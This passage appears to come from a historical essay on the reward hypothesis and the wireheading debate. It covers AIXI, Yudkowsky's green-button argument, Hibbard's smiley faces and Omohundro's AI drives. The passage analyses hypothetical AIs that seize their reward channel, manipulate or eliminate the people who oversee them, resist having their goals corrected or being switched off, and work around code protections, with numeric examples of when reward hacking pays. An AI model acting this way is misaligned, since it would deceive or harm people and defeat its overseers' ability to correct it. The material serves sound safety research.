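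In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues give the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The fifth requires that putting the same step before either of two possible futures rescales the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. A goal can be written as a reward if and only if it meets all five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax, though it keeps agents that maximise a reward signal as an important special case.

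These results are about whether Alice can put her goal into numbers, not what Bob will do if he can reach the machine that sends him the numbers. A goal that violates one of the conditions is a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, but not evidence against a forecast of wireheading.

*Reward is enough* makes a more ambitious claim about what reward can produce. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), with Sutton among them, propose that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and that reward is therefore enough to drive behaviour that shows abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. They are cautious about whether agents will converge on such behaviour. In the version reproduced in a slide review by Wang, agents that learn by trial and error "could learn" behaviour with most or all of these abilities. In a disclaimer quoted in a reader's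 notes on the paper, Silver and his co-authors offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say that the outcome will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's built-in biases. Any forecast that training will produce an agent that seizes its reward depends on the same three things.

### The "Era of Experience" exchange

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint of a book chapter. They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. The reward would come from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy consumption, which a neural network would combine to suit each user's request. For someone who asked to get fitter, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's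 reported satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so that a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of independent learning. Silver and Sutton offer this as a sketch of one possible approach.

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that powerful future AI will consist of such agents, but expects the plan for steering them to fail. He considers what an AI would do to maximise each of the proposed rewards. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise for ever on pain of death, or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. If the reward included the user's feedback, the AI could force the user to give good feedback, which would be a very direct form of reward seizure. He argues that adjusting the mixture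 of measurements does not help if every available mixture is dangerous.

All of these examples assume that the AI maximises its reward. Byrnes does not think that real agents would do so exactly, and he treats the difference as a second problem. The agents he has in mind judge plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward to come. Training pulls this estimate towards the actual reward, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar situations. He compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned judgement is against it, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction go further and take naltrexone. Byrnes describes this as essentially editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

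An AI that did the equivalent would be tampering with its reward to protect its present goals from the reward signal, which is nearly the opposite of a wirehead's reason. Developers who see an agent interfere with its reward function therefore cannot conclude that it wants reward. They also cannot assume that an agent has no motive to interfere just because it doesn't seem to want reward.

Byrnes does not extend his forecast to current language models trained with human feedback, which he thinks get most of their apparent kindness from imitating human text. He also expects reinforcement learning agents to look manageable for some time, because developers will switch off an agent that misbehaves and change its reward. He expects this to keep working until an agent can plan around being switched off, and then to fail abruptly. If he is right, years of well-behaved products would be weak evidence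 against the danger, but his forecast would also be hard to test before agents become dangerous.

### How far the risk writers relied on the hypothesis

Byrnes says the flaws in Silver and Sutton's plan were already well known in 2011, and cites Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* from that year. But the older arguments for wireheading did not need the reward hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter contrast reward maximisers with agents that value states of the world, which would make little sense if having a goal always meant wanting a signal.

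In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind can pursue goals without anything like a pleasure meter. He wrote it three years before the date Abel and colleagues give for Sutton's wording of the reward hypothesis. The passage from *Superintelligence* that Turner criticises is about what reinforcement learning typically creates, not about all goals.

The reward hypothesis would be relevant to a prediction that every capable agent will wirehead, whatever its design, but it would not be enough to support that prediction. An economist can describe a thirsty person's choices as maximising a number, but the person wants water and may never have heard of the number. Reading the hypothesis as a discovery about what agents want repeats Yudkowsky's wirehead fallacy in mathematical form.

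The risk writers adopted reinforcement learning's description of the agent as maximising reward but dropped the stipulation that the agent cannot alter the reward function. This is a fair way to reason about an agent that maximises reward by definition, because a physical machine may well be able to reach its own reward channel. Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise reward is easier to challenge, because it assumes both that training converges and that the resulting system has reward as its goal. Sutton and Barto themselves use the word "informally" to introduce the statement that the agent's goal is to maximise its total reward.

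## AIXI and the control of its reward channel, 2000 to 2012

Hutter expressed as an equation the goal that Sutton and Barto had stated informally for the reinforcement learning agent. His ideal agent, AIXI, maximises reward by definition and plans without error over every environment that a computer could simulate. Predictions about AIXI therefore avoid the doubts about training and foresight that complicate forecasts for real machines. If any capable agent would take control of its reward, AIXI should, but Hutter and Yudkowsky reached different conclusions about whether it would.

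### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter first set out the model in April 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an input consisting of an observation and a reward, which the paper calls "credit". The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its future credits. Hutter thought that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans, but that designers usually know neither the right utility function nor the environment in advance. In his model, the environment, which includes any human trainer, supplies the credit as the agent acts.

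AIXI could find the best action by looking ahead if it knew its environment. Because it does not, it considers every program that could be producing its inputs. It learns by discarding programs whose output does not match what has happened so far, as Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Hutter took this preference for short programs from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

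In cycle *k*, AIXI chooses the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

where

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle that AIXI plans for.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle *k*.
- *q* is a program that might be producing AIXI's inputs, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
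- *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of observations and rewards that it prints when it runs *q* on those actions.
- *W* is the combined weight of all programs that fit both the past and one imagined future.
- Each Σ in the upper formula adds up the results for every input AIXI might receive in that cycle. Each max picks the best action for that cycle, and arg max returns the action itself.

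The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. AIXI considers a complete future, adds up its rewards and multiplies the total by *W*. It then works backwards from cycle *m*, averaging over the inputs, which it cannot control, and choosing the best action at each cycle. This gives it a value for each action available in the present. It takes the action with the highest value, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

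Suppose AIXI controls the can-collecting robot and has never pressed the test button. For simplicity, suppose also that only two programs fit its history. In one, only cans earn points. In the other, which is 10 bits longer, pressing the button also works and earns 1,000 points. The odds against a working button are then 1,024 to 1. The robot loses 50 points if it tries the button and nothing happens, but if the button works, it gains an extra 950 points on that shift and every later one. With *N* shifts left, the robot should try the button if 950 × *N* exceeds 50 × 1,024, which requires at least 54 shifts.

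A simple trial-and-error learner has to hit the button by chance, but AIXI presses it deliberately to find out what it does. If the counter jumps, AIXI discards the program in which only cans count. The full equation covers infinitely many other programs, including some in which pressing the button ends all reward, so AIXI's decision to press it also depends on how short those programs are.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback, while arguing that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His 2000 paper describes a version with limits on program length and running time, which searches through all programs up to the chosen length. A limit of 100 bits already allows about 10³⁰ programs. Predictions about AIXI are therefore deduced from an equation,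 and applying them to a buildable machine assumes that the machine resembles AIXI in the relevant respects.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI receives observations and rewards from the world and sends actions back, and nothing else passes between them. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* uses the term "Cartesian barrier" for this arrangement, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The programs in AIXI's equation describe only the world beyond the barrier. But a physical approximation of AIXI would be part of that world, and other things in it could heat, damage or reprogram it.

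AIXI could plan to wirehead by seizing control of its reward. The reward button, its wire and the person who presses it are all part of the environment AIXI models, so it can predict what would happen if it took control of them. It has no comparable way to represent an edit to its own planning procedure. The AIXI equation therefore applies directly to reward seizure but has little bearing on an agent that rewrites its goals.

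AIXI also handles its own destruction badly. Its equation adds up rewards until cycle *m* regardless of what happens to the machine. A program can imitate death by giving zero reward forever after some event, but an agent that has never died has to infer the danger from indirect evidence.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) says a specialist should notice, for example, that Hutter's equations imply that AIXI will try to gain control of its reward channel and that it may drop an anvil on its own head. In a physical machine, the second problem might keep the agent from succeeding at the first, since a robot that breaks its own computer cannot hold on to its reward for long. Predicting that a real approximation of AIXI would succeed in controlling its reward therefore also requires assuming that it has learned to protect its hardware.

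### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Hutter warned in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005, pp. 238–239) that a clever enough agent might raise its own reward by threatening the people who teach it or manipulating them psychologically. He regarded this as a social problem that would come with any successful AI, not just AIXI, because anything more intelligent than humans could manipulate them.

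Hutter then considered a setting without humans to manipulate, for example one where the reward helps the agent survive. He thought AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback, but would probably resist because this was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic consequences later.

The passage is partly a warning and partly a reassurance. Hutter thought that an agent dependent on human approval could seize its reward in a mild way, and he did not suggest that greater intelligence would prevent this. But it is hard to agree that the problem has nothing to do with AIXI's design. A superior intelligence may be able to manipulate its teachers whatever it values, but an agent that maximises the reward they give always has a reason to do so.

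The reassurance about direct hacking depends on survival, which does not appear in the equation. AIXI values survival only because a working machine can receive more reward. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 per day, honest work earns 0.5 on average, and AIXI plans 10,000 days ahead. Its choice might look like this:

| Plan | Reward per day | Days before reward stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
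| Work honestly | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Hack the reward and neglect upkeep | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hack the reward and maintain power and repairs | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Hutter's argument rules out a reckless hack, which ends too soon, but not a careful one, which earns more reward than honest work despite some risk. With these numbers, AIXI should hack its reward whenever it can make the result last more than half as long as honest work.

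A rigged reward need not harm AIXI. Even if its designers meant the reward to keep the machine alive, AIXI could fake the reward and still keep itself alive. It receives its observations separately from its reward, so it could still see that its battery was running low, and it would have a reason to recharge because a flat battery would end the rigged reward. The comparison with drugs obscures this possibility because a human addict cannot easily separate the pleasure of heroin from the damage it does to the body and to the judgement needed to look after it.

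### The green button and the internal counter

In January 2005, Yudkowsky argued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that AIXI would take control. According to AlexMennen's (2013) summary of the argument on LessWrong's wiki, AIXI would be able to find ways to control its reward channel, so it would not do what its users tried to train it to do.

Users can train an agent with a reward button as long as their approval is its best source of reward. They press the button when the agent does good work, so it works well to get them to press it. Once the agent can freely press the button itself, nothing users do with the button gives it a reason to serve them.

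Yudkowsky made a related point to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expected programmers to learn how to teach a machine morality through experience. If they built a purely selfish AI that depended on them for most of its information, it would behave well because doing so served its own interests, and they would conclude that their method worked. Yudkowsky warned that this failure could go unnoticed until the AI no longer needed them. He wanted developers to test their training plans in thought experiments on AIXI, because it is defined exactly and they could not answer an objection by vaguely promising some future feature.

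In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message sent to SL4 on 21 January, Yudkowsky (2005) describes how a proof about AIXI could mislead its designers. He was looking for an *invariant*, a property that designers could prove a self-improving AI would keep however much it changed itself. He supposed that someone had built a physical, self-improving version of AIXI with the invariant "maximize reward channel". Such an AI might change what "reward channel" referred to, from the big green button attached to the machine to an internal counter, and the theorem would still hold but be useless.

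Yudkowsky then considered AIXI working exactly as Hutter had specified. He wrote that this agent would reshape its entire future light cone (everything it could ever affect) to maximise the probability that its reward channel stayed at its maximum. It would give no weight to anything else, including human lives. He stated this claim without qualification, although he had hedged his claim about the counter with "might".

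Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if the agent plans far ahead and the reward has an upper limit. Such an agent would keep acting after its reward counter was full, whereas the rat at its lever more or less stopped there. Suppose AIXI already receives the maximum of 1 point per day, expects this to continue for 10,000 days, and sees a 1 per cent chance that someone will disconnect it tomorrow. That risk lowers its expected total by about 100 points. Halving the risk would recover about 50 of them, and the agent has no other use for its time. It would go on removing ever smaller risks, including people who could switch it off.

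The argument depends on the equation's goal being a sum of inputs. If the equation were rewritten to maximise something else in the input stream, such as the picture from a camera, AIXI would still have the same kind of incentive to arrange its inputs. Ring and Orseau later formally analysed altered inputs.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against the "wirehead fallacy" in *Creating Friendly AI*, which was about an AI that judges a short-circuit by its present goals for the outside world. Greater intelligence makes such an AI less likely to wirehead. AIXI also judges plans by its present goal, but that goal is to maximize its reward signal, so the same reasoning leads it to take control of the signal, and greater intelligence makes it better at doing so.

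The green button exposes a gap in the earlier argument. An AI can protect its present goal only if that goal refers to something definite. During normal operation the button and the counter give identical readings, so a phrase like "reward channel" could refer to either. An AI that valued presses of the button would refuse to replace them with the counter, but one that valued whatever satisfied the formal definition could switch to the counter without giving up its goal. In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky had left open the similar question of whether his noise-making AI valued the noise or the microphone signal. By 2005 this problem had become one of his main worries, and he wanted the AI itself to help check that the formal goal matched the programmers' intention.

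Yudkowsky also saw AIXI as one example of a wider problem. In October 2004, in a thread titled *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, he agreed with a correspondent's worry that someone might define a utility function carelessly, and called that the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell. The correspondent was discussing the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, and thought it had inherited the problem from AIXI. On this view, an agent without a reward signal could be just as dangerous if its designers specified the wrong goal.

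### Whether Hutter had agreed

Seven years after the SL4 message, Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to agree with him. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* responded to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting AI systems that only give advice. In a parenthesis, Yudkowsky named Hutter as an exception to the rule that designers rarely recognise flaws in their own work, saying that Hutter had realised, after discussion with the institute's staff, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

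A reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this and posted his answer in the comments. "I never said that," Hutter replied. "These are mainly open questions." He said his 2012 paper on whether intelligence can explode gave a fuller account of his views.

The reader had also asked Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the post, for a source. Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit between Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber, who resisted Yudkowsky's argument but later agreed. Shulman had written elsewhere that the argument convinced "the AIXI originators", which the reader had taken to mean Hutter. In the same remark, Shulman said that nobody had offered a proof of what a real AIXI implementation, embedded in the world, would do.

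Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He suggested that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had accepted. He also said his own memory might be wrong, and proposed a recorded conversation to settle the matter. He said he clearly remembered Hutter responding to the worry with a variant of AIXI called the "Azathoth Equation", which discounted future reward so steeply that the agent would sit in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

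The variant shows how much the forecast depends on the planning horizon. If the value of a reward halves with every second of delay, everything beyond the first five seconds is about 3 per cent of the total value of a steady reward. If a plan to overpower the staff takes a minute to produce a reward, that reward is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its undiscounted value. Such an agent would wirehead immediately but would have little reason to seize anything it did not already control. With a long horizon, AIXI would avoid a reckless hack, as Hutter argued, but would have more reason to secure its reward against people.

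Another comment quoted the passage from Hutter's book. A further one reported that he had discussed wireheading after a talk at a 2010 conference, where he claimed he could prove that it would not happen in some cases, though not in all. Neither comment supports the statement that he expected AIXI to kill its users. The closest he came in the book was to raise the possibility that agents would threaten their teachers, and he leaned towards thinking that they would not hack their reward directly.

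This evidence is too weak to show that Hutter agreed with Yudkowsky before 2012. A private conversation may have happened, but the only accounts of it are from memory, and Shulman's is about someone else. Hutter's published statements up to then were more hesitant than Yudkowsky's version in both content and wording.

Hutter's published position later changed. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward. They review the arguments that agents such as AIXI would seek such power, "including over us", and look for a design that would avoid it. Their view is close to what Yudkowsky had claimed on SL4, but it is poor evidence of what Hutter thought in 2005, when he expected AIXI to resist.

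### Human happiness as a reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 to make human happiness the reward. His article *Super-Intelligent Machines* suggested building AIs to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and using that happiness to reinforce the AIs' behaviour. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was co-editing. He asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

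Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning is a general framework, while Yudkowsky's criticism was about a particular kind of neural network.

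In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered that the AI could certainly tell the two apart, but that sorting things into good and bad examples takes information that isn't in the things themselves. He imagined a training set of 15 items, in which three human smiles were good and 12 others, such as dogs, cats and boats, were bad. The AI later meets 18 new items, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories.

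There are 262,144 (2¹⁸) ways to sort the 18 new items into good and bad, and the original labels are logically compatible with all of them. One grouping counts only the two human smiles as good, while another also includes the three smiley faces. An AI of any intelligence could see the difference between these groupings and still use the one its designers did not want. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power would not help, because the missing information is about what the designers meant.

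Hibbard had meanwhile changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning what counts as happiness, using human agreement as its reinforcement. Yudkowsky thought this left the same problem in place, because the AI might count tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

Hibbard (2006), replying three days later under the same subject line, predicted that the AI would learn the human consensus. He argued that people depend on shared classifications to understand each other, and that nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. An AI reinforced for agreeing with people would therefore learn to classify such cases as they do. He thought his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI, but that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly for ever. He also said he would intervene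 if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

Hibbard had a reasonable point about ordinary cases, since 15 examples are very few and a capable learner could collect far more evidence about what people mean. But his answer assumed that the reinforcement measured agreement with people. If it measured a sound or signal that usually accompanied agreement, the AI could understand the human consensus perfectly and still have a reason to produce the signal without the agreement.

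In Yudkowsky's story of the smiley faces, the AI makes things that meet its learned standard for happy humans, much as a robot trained only among shiny cans might go on to collect anything shiny. It need not touch its reward register or threaten anyone who operates it, so the story is not quite a prediction of reward seizure. The argument concerns what a system learns from its training examples. It applies to a system that values states of the world if the states it has learned to value are not those its designers had in mind.

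Yudkowsky was not forecasting that capable machines would be reward maximisers either. He told Hibbard that reinforcement learning was "not the true Way" and that, according to his model of intelligence, it was not enough to produce intelligence. He wanted to illustrate the problem with AIXI, but thought introducing it would take too much space. He had also given up on much of his own earlier work, and could not think offhand of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

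Hibbard eventually conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that his proposal was unsafe, though for a different reason. He wrote that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He called this an example of the general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described on page 239 of his book and Dewey in *Learning What to Value*. Hibbard had defended reinforcement learning for years, but he now took Hutter's page, which also contains the comparison with hard drugs, as a warning.

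He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but said his admission had made it moot. The error he acknowledged would remain even if an AI never confused people with pictures and measured each person's satisfaction exactly, because it would still score higher by making people easier to satisfy.

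## Omohundro's argument that rational agents reject counterfeit utility, 2007 to 2008

AIXI would take control of its reward channel because it values only reward. Omohundro considered machines with almost any goal, provided they could understand and rewrite themselves, and concluded that most would work hard to avoid wireheading. He used the term *counterfeit utility* for a high reading on a machine's own measure of success that does not reflect real gains.

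Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build a self-improving AI. He explained his reasoning at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, in a speech he published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made the argument well known. He also gave a ten-minute version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and posted the text as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

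Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless explicitly counteracted. He expected even a chess-playing robot to resist being switched off and to steal resources, because both would help it win more games. But the same reasoning led him to the reassuring conclusion that rational agents would avoid wireheading.

### How a machine would come to have a utility function

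Omohundro started from a system of any design that acts in whatever way is most likely to achieve its goal, whether or not engineers had written a utility function into it. The goal might at first be implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a machine that could improve itself would realise that its later versions would also make changes, and that its present goal had to be clear for them to serve it. As Omohundro put it in Memphis, an agent that loves books might, if its goal was unclear, end up burning them at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist.

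The machine would also have a reason to make its preferences consistent. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. If each drive costs $5 in petrol, this person spends $15 on every lap and ends up back at the start. He called this a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards. He relied on his own reworked version of a theorem from economics, under which an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it had a utility function and always chose the action with the highest expected utility.

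Animals can keep their vulnerabilities for a long time. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution had prepared the bird only for situations its ancestors had faced. A self-improving machine could search for its weaknesses before anything exposed them, so he expected it to come much closer to the economists' ideal of a rational agent.

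Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop a powerful machine from changing itself. If its designers blocked access to its code, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they made it averse to editing itself, it might build another machine to do the work. On this view, protected code like Lenat's in Eurisko would not stop a powerful machine for long, and the machine would leave its score alone only if it had a reason to.

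### Why the chess machine refuses

Omohundro stressed that a rational agent keeps its beliefs separate from its values. Its decision rule is the formula given earlier for a utility agent, with the utility function tied to the present:

a* = arg max(a) Σ B(s | a) · u₀(s)

Here a* is the action the agent chooses, and u₀(s) is the utility of the future *s* under the utility function the agent has before it acts. As before, B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to *s* following action *a*.

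The agent chooses the action whose outcome has the highest expected utility under its present utility function, u₀. The word "present" matters when the action changes the agent's own program, because the altered machine may act on a new utility function, u₁. The agent therefore needs to know about u₁ to predict what will happen, but it still judges the result by u₀.

Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win in the future. It keeps a tally of its wins in memory. Suppose it has time for 1,000 games and wins 60 per cent of them. If it keeps playing, it expects 600 wins. If it rewrites itself to increase the tally instead, it predicts that its successor will spend all its time counting and win no games, so the plan's expected utility is 0. The machine therefore keeps playing, and it would do so even if the tally could reach a trillion, because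 its utility counts only games won. In the 2008 passage that makes this argument, which Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro includes the condition that the machine's model of the world must correctly represent "games of chess" and "winning".

The machine also has a reason to keep its tally accurate, since the tally shows how well it is playing. If a false tally made a poor opening look good, the machine might win only half its games, which would mean 100 fewer wins over its lifetime. Or suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some part of its program will take over the tally and stop the chess. Its expected total would then be only 570 wins. A safeguard that removes this risk but takes the time of 10 games would raise the total to 594, so the machine should install it.

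In the paper's abstract, which Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted on its website, Omohundro predicted that rationality will lead "almost all systems" to protect their utility functions and the systems that measure their utility. In the San Francisco talk, he suggested that machines would copy their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places.

Omohundro was more confident that machines would try to protect themselves than that they would succeed. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, he predicts that the machine will "work hard" to prevent wireheading, which is a claim about its motives. He also said in 2007 that the balance of power between attack and defence in such systems was a critical question that people were only beginning to understand. He knew that at least one program, Eurisko, had failed to protect its measurements, and he retold the story of its H59, which he called a "parasite"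 rule.

### The same machine with a different goal

Now suppose the chess machine has the same beliefs, follows the same rule and still judges every plan by its present utility function, but u₀(s) is the number its memory register will hold at the end of the future *s*. Playing 1,000 games would leave 600 in the register, while overwriting it would leave, say, 1,000,000. The machine therefore overwrites the register, after which it has no reason to play chess.

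Goal preservation makes this harder to correct. If the designers offer to replace the machine's utility function with one that counts real wins, the machine predicts that it would then play honestly and finish with 600 in its register. Its present function counts that as a loss of 999,400, so it has a reason to resist. The machine that values real wins would refuse to switch to the register-based function, because it would expect to win no more games after the change.

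Removing vulnerabilities would not correct the goal either. Preferring a larger number in a register to a smaller one is consistent, and the machine wastes nothing by its own standards when it stops playing chess. It would also guard the register against anyone who might lower the number, much as AIXI would guard its reward. An observer might even think the machine was protecting its measurements from corruption.

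In Memphis, Omohundro said that whether an AI would wirehead "depends very critically on exactly how you formulate your utility function". A chess robot that aimed to make the number in its register as big as possible would be open to a sub-program that simply increased the number. He compared this to a rat hitting the lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. He advised defining utility by what the designers actually want to happen in the world.

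So Omohundro did not predict that every rational agent would refuse counterfeit utility. His "almost all" depends on the additional assumption that most machines will end up with utility functions about the world. The theorem about vulnerabilities cannot support this assumption, because it applies equally to both chess machines.

### When a machine would change its utility function

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored somewhere physical. One is a machine whose utility is how long its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by changing what is stored. He called this function very obscure and doubted that anyone would want to build such a machine. Another is a machine whose utility function takes up so much memory that it might delete parts it did not expect to use, though he thought this was not very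 likely either.

Omohundro found a case suggested by Carl Shulman more interesting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will attack a machine and reduce its utility by 100 units, an expected loss of 10. The machine could rewrite itself to value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and show the rival its new code. If this lowers the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, and revenge would reduce its utility by another 50 units, the expected loss falls to 1.5. The machine therefore does better by its present utility function if it changes that function. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's AI rejected an instinct to retaliate because it would save only a millisecond. Shulman's machine gains much more because its rival can see the change and may decide not to attack.

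These machines change their utility functions because their present functions favour doing so, so they still follow the decision rule. The register machine is a different case because it counterfeits utility while leaving its utility function unchanged.

### The murder pill

Yudkowsky made a parallel argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Some people had told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replied that an AI might be able to change its motives but have no motive to do so. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently preferred that other people not die.

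After taking the pill, he might be delighted with the results, but he would be judging them by u₁, and he uses u₀ to decide whether to take it. This example is about rewriting one's goals. A pill that made him believe everyone was safe while people were dying would be closer to counterfeit utility, and he would have the same reason to refuse it. Someone who cared only about *feeling* sure that other people were safe would have a reason to take that pill, just as the register machine has a reason to overwrite its register.

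The argument covers only changes that an agent makes knowingly, and Yudkowsky then discussed mistakes. He pointed out that engineers use formal proofs to check a chip with 155 million transistors because they cannot repair it after selling it. A proof with ten billion steps can be as reliable as one with ten, but a person reading the longer one would be too likely to miss an error, and the software of the time could not design and verify an entire chip by itself. Yampolskiy later objected that no real agent could perfectly predict the effects of its own changes.

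In a 2011 version, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky offers the pill to Gandhi. He concludes only with a "folk theorem" that rational agents will preserve their utility functions "under ordinary circumstances".

### Why people take drugs

Humans are intelligent, yet many seem happy to counterfeit utility. Yampolskiy, citing Omohundro, lists forged money, exam cheating, paid product reviews, fake branded goods and sex with contraception as everyday equivalents of wireheading.

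But most of these people are not fooling themselves. A forger wants the things that money can buy, and forged notes will buy them as long as shopkeepers accept them. The forger corrupts society's measure of value. Similarly, when schools tied teachers' pay to test results, some teachers helped their pupils cheat. The teachers got what they wanted, but the schools lost a useful measure of learning. In such cases, one part of a system can benefit from a false measurement at the expense of the whole. Omohundro similarly said that a machine with many components may act irrationally as a whole because its parts are each rational but in conflict.

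Drugs are a better test, because users often know that the pleasure does not reflect success elsewhere in their lives. Omohundro could reply that people are not rational agents in the economists' sense. Like the bird at the bumper, they have weaknesses that evolution had little chance to remove. In 2007, Omohundro expected economic theory to describe AIs much better than it describes people. Tomasik adds that if a drug were common enough in an animal's environment, evolution would eventually favour animals that did not find it very rewarding.

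If, as this reply holds, people who take drugs are not evidence against Omohundro's argument, then people who refuse them are not strong evidence for it. Hibbard says that he does not become a meth addict because his motives are defined in terms of his model of the world, which he can use to predict what the drug would do to him. His explanation fits Omohundro's argument, but it rests only on his own introspection.

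People may also differ in what they value. In his 2014 essay, Tomasik gives the example of a parent who counts their own happiness in full and that of each of their two children at half weight. Suppose the parent's happiness is 60 and each child's is 70, for a total of 130. Nozick's experience machine would raise the parent's happiness to 100 and make them believe that the children were thriving, but without a parent to look after them, the children's happiness would fall to 20 each. The total would fall to 120, so the parent stays out. A parent who cared only about their own happiness would compare 100 with 60 and go in. This parent would not be making a mistake and would be in much the same position as the register machine.

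### Mistaking the tally for the game

A machine that would avoid counterfeit utility when it recognised it might still fail to recognise it. Suppose the chess machine learned what winning is by watching its tally. Wins and increases in the tally have always occurred together, like presses of AIXI's green button and readings on its internal counter. If the machine's concept of winning were "the tally went up", it could overwrite the tally and count the result as a long run of wins.

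One could reply that this machine values increases in the tally, so it is correct by its own standards and its designers made the mistake. This reply preserves the logic of Omohundro's argument but makes it less useful for forecasting, because no one can tell whether the machine will wirehead without first finding out what its concepts refer to. Omohundro requires that the machine represent winning correctly, which leaves that problem to the designers.

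A machine that calculates utility from data inside itself need not confuse counterfeit utility with real utility, because it chooses a plan by evaluating the future it predicts beforehand. Faked data might produce a very high value, but only after the machine had carried out the plan.

Tomasik turns this point into a rough design. The design separates the machinery that forms beliefs and evaluates outcomes from the machinery that chooses actions, and prevents the agent from tampering directly with its sensors, beliefs or utility function. The agent can then get a higher evaluation only by changing the outside world. Tomasik recognised that an AI would eventually have to modify these protected parts to become smarter. He expected it to evaluate each proposed change using the unmodified versions, and thought it might guard its goals more carefully than most people do, because it could store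 them digitally with error correction.

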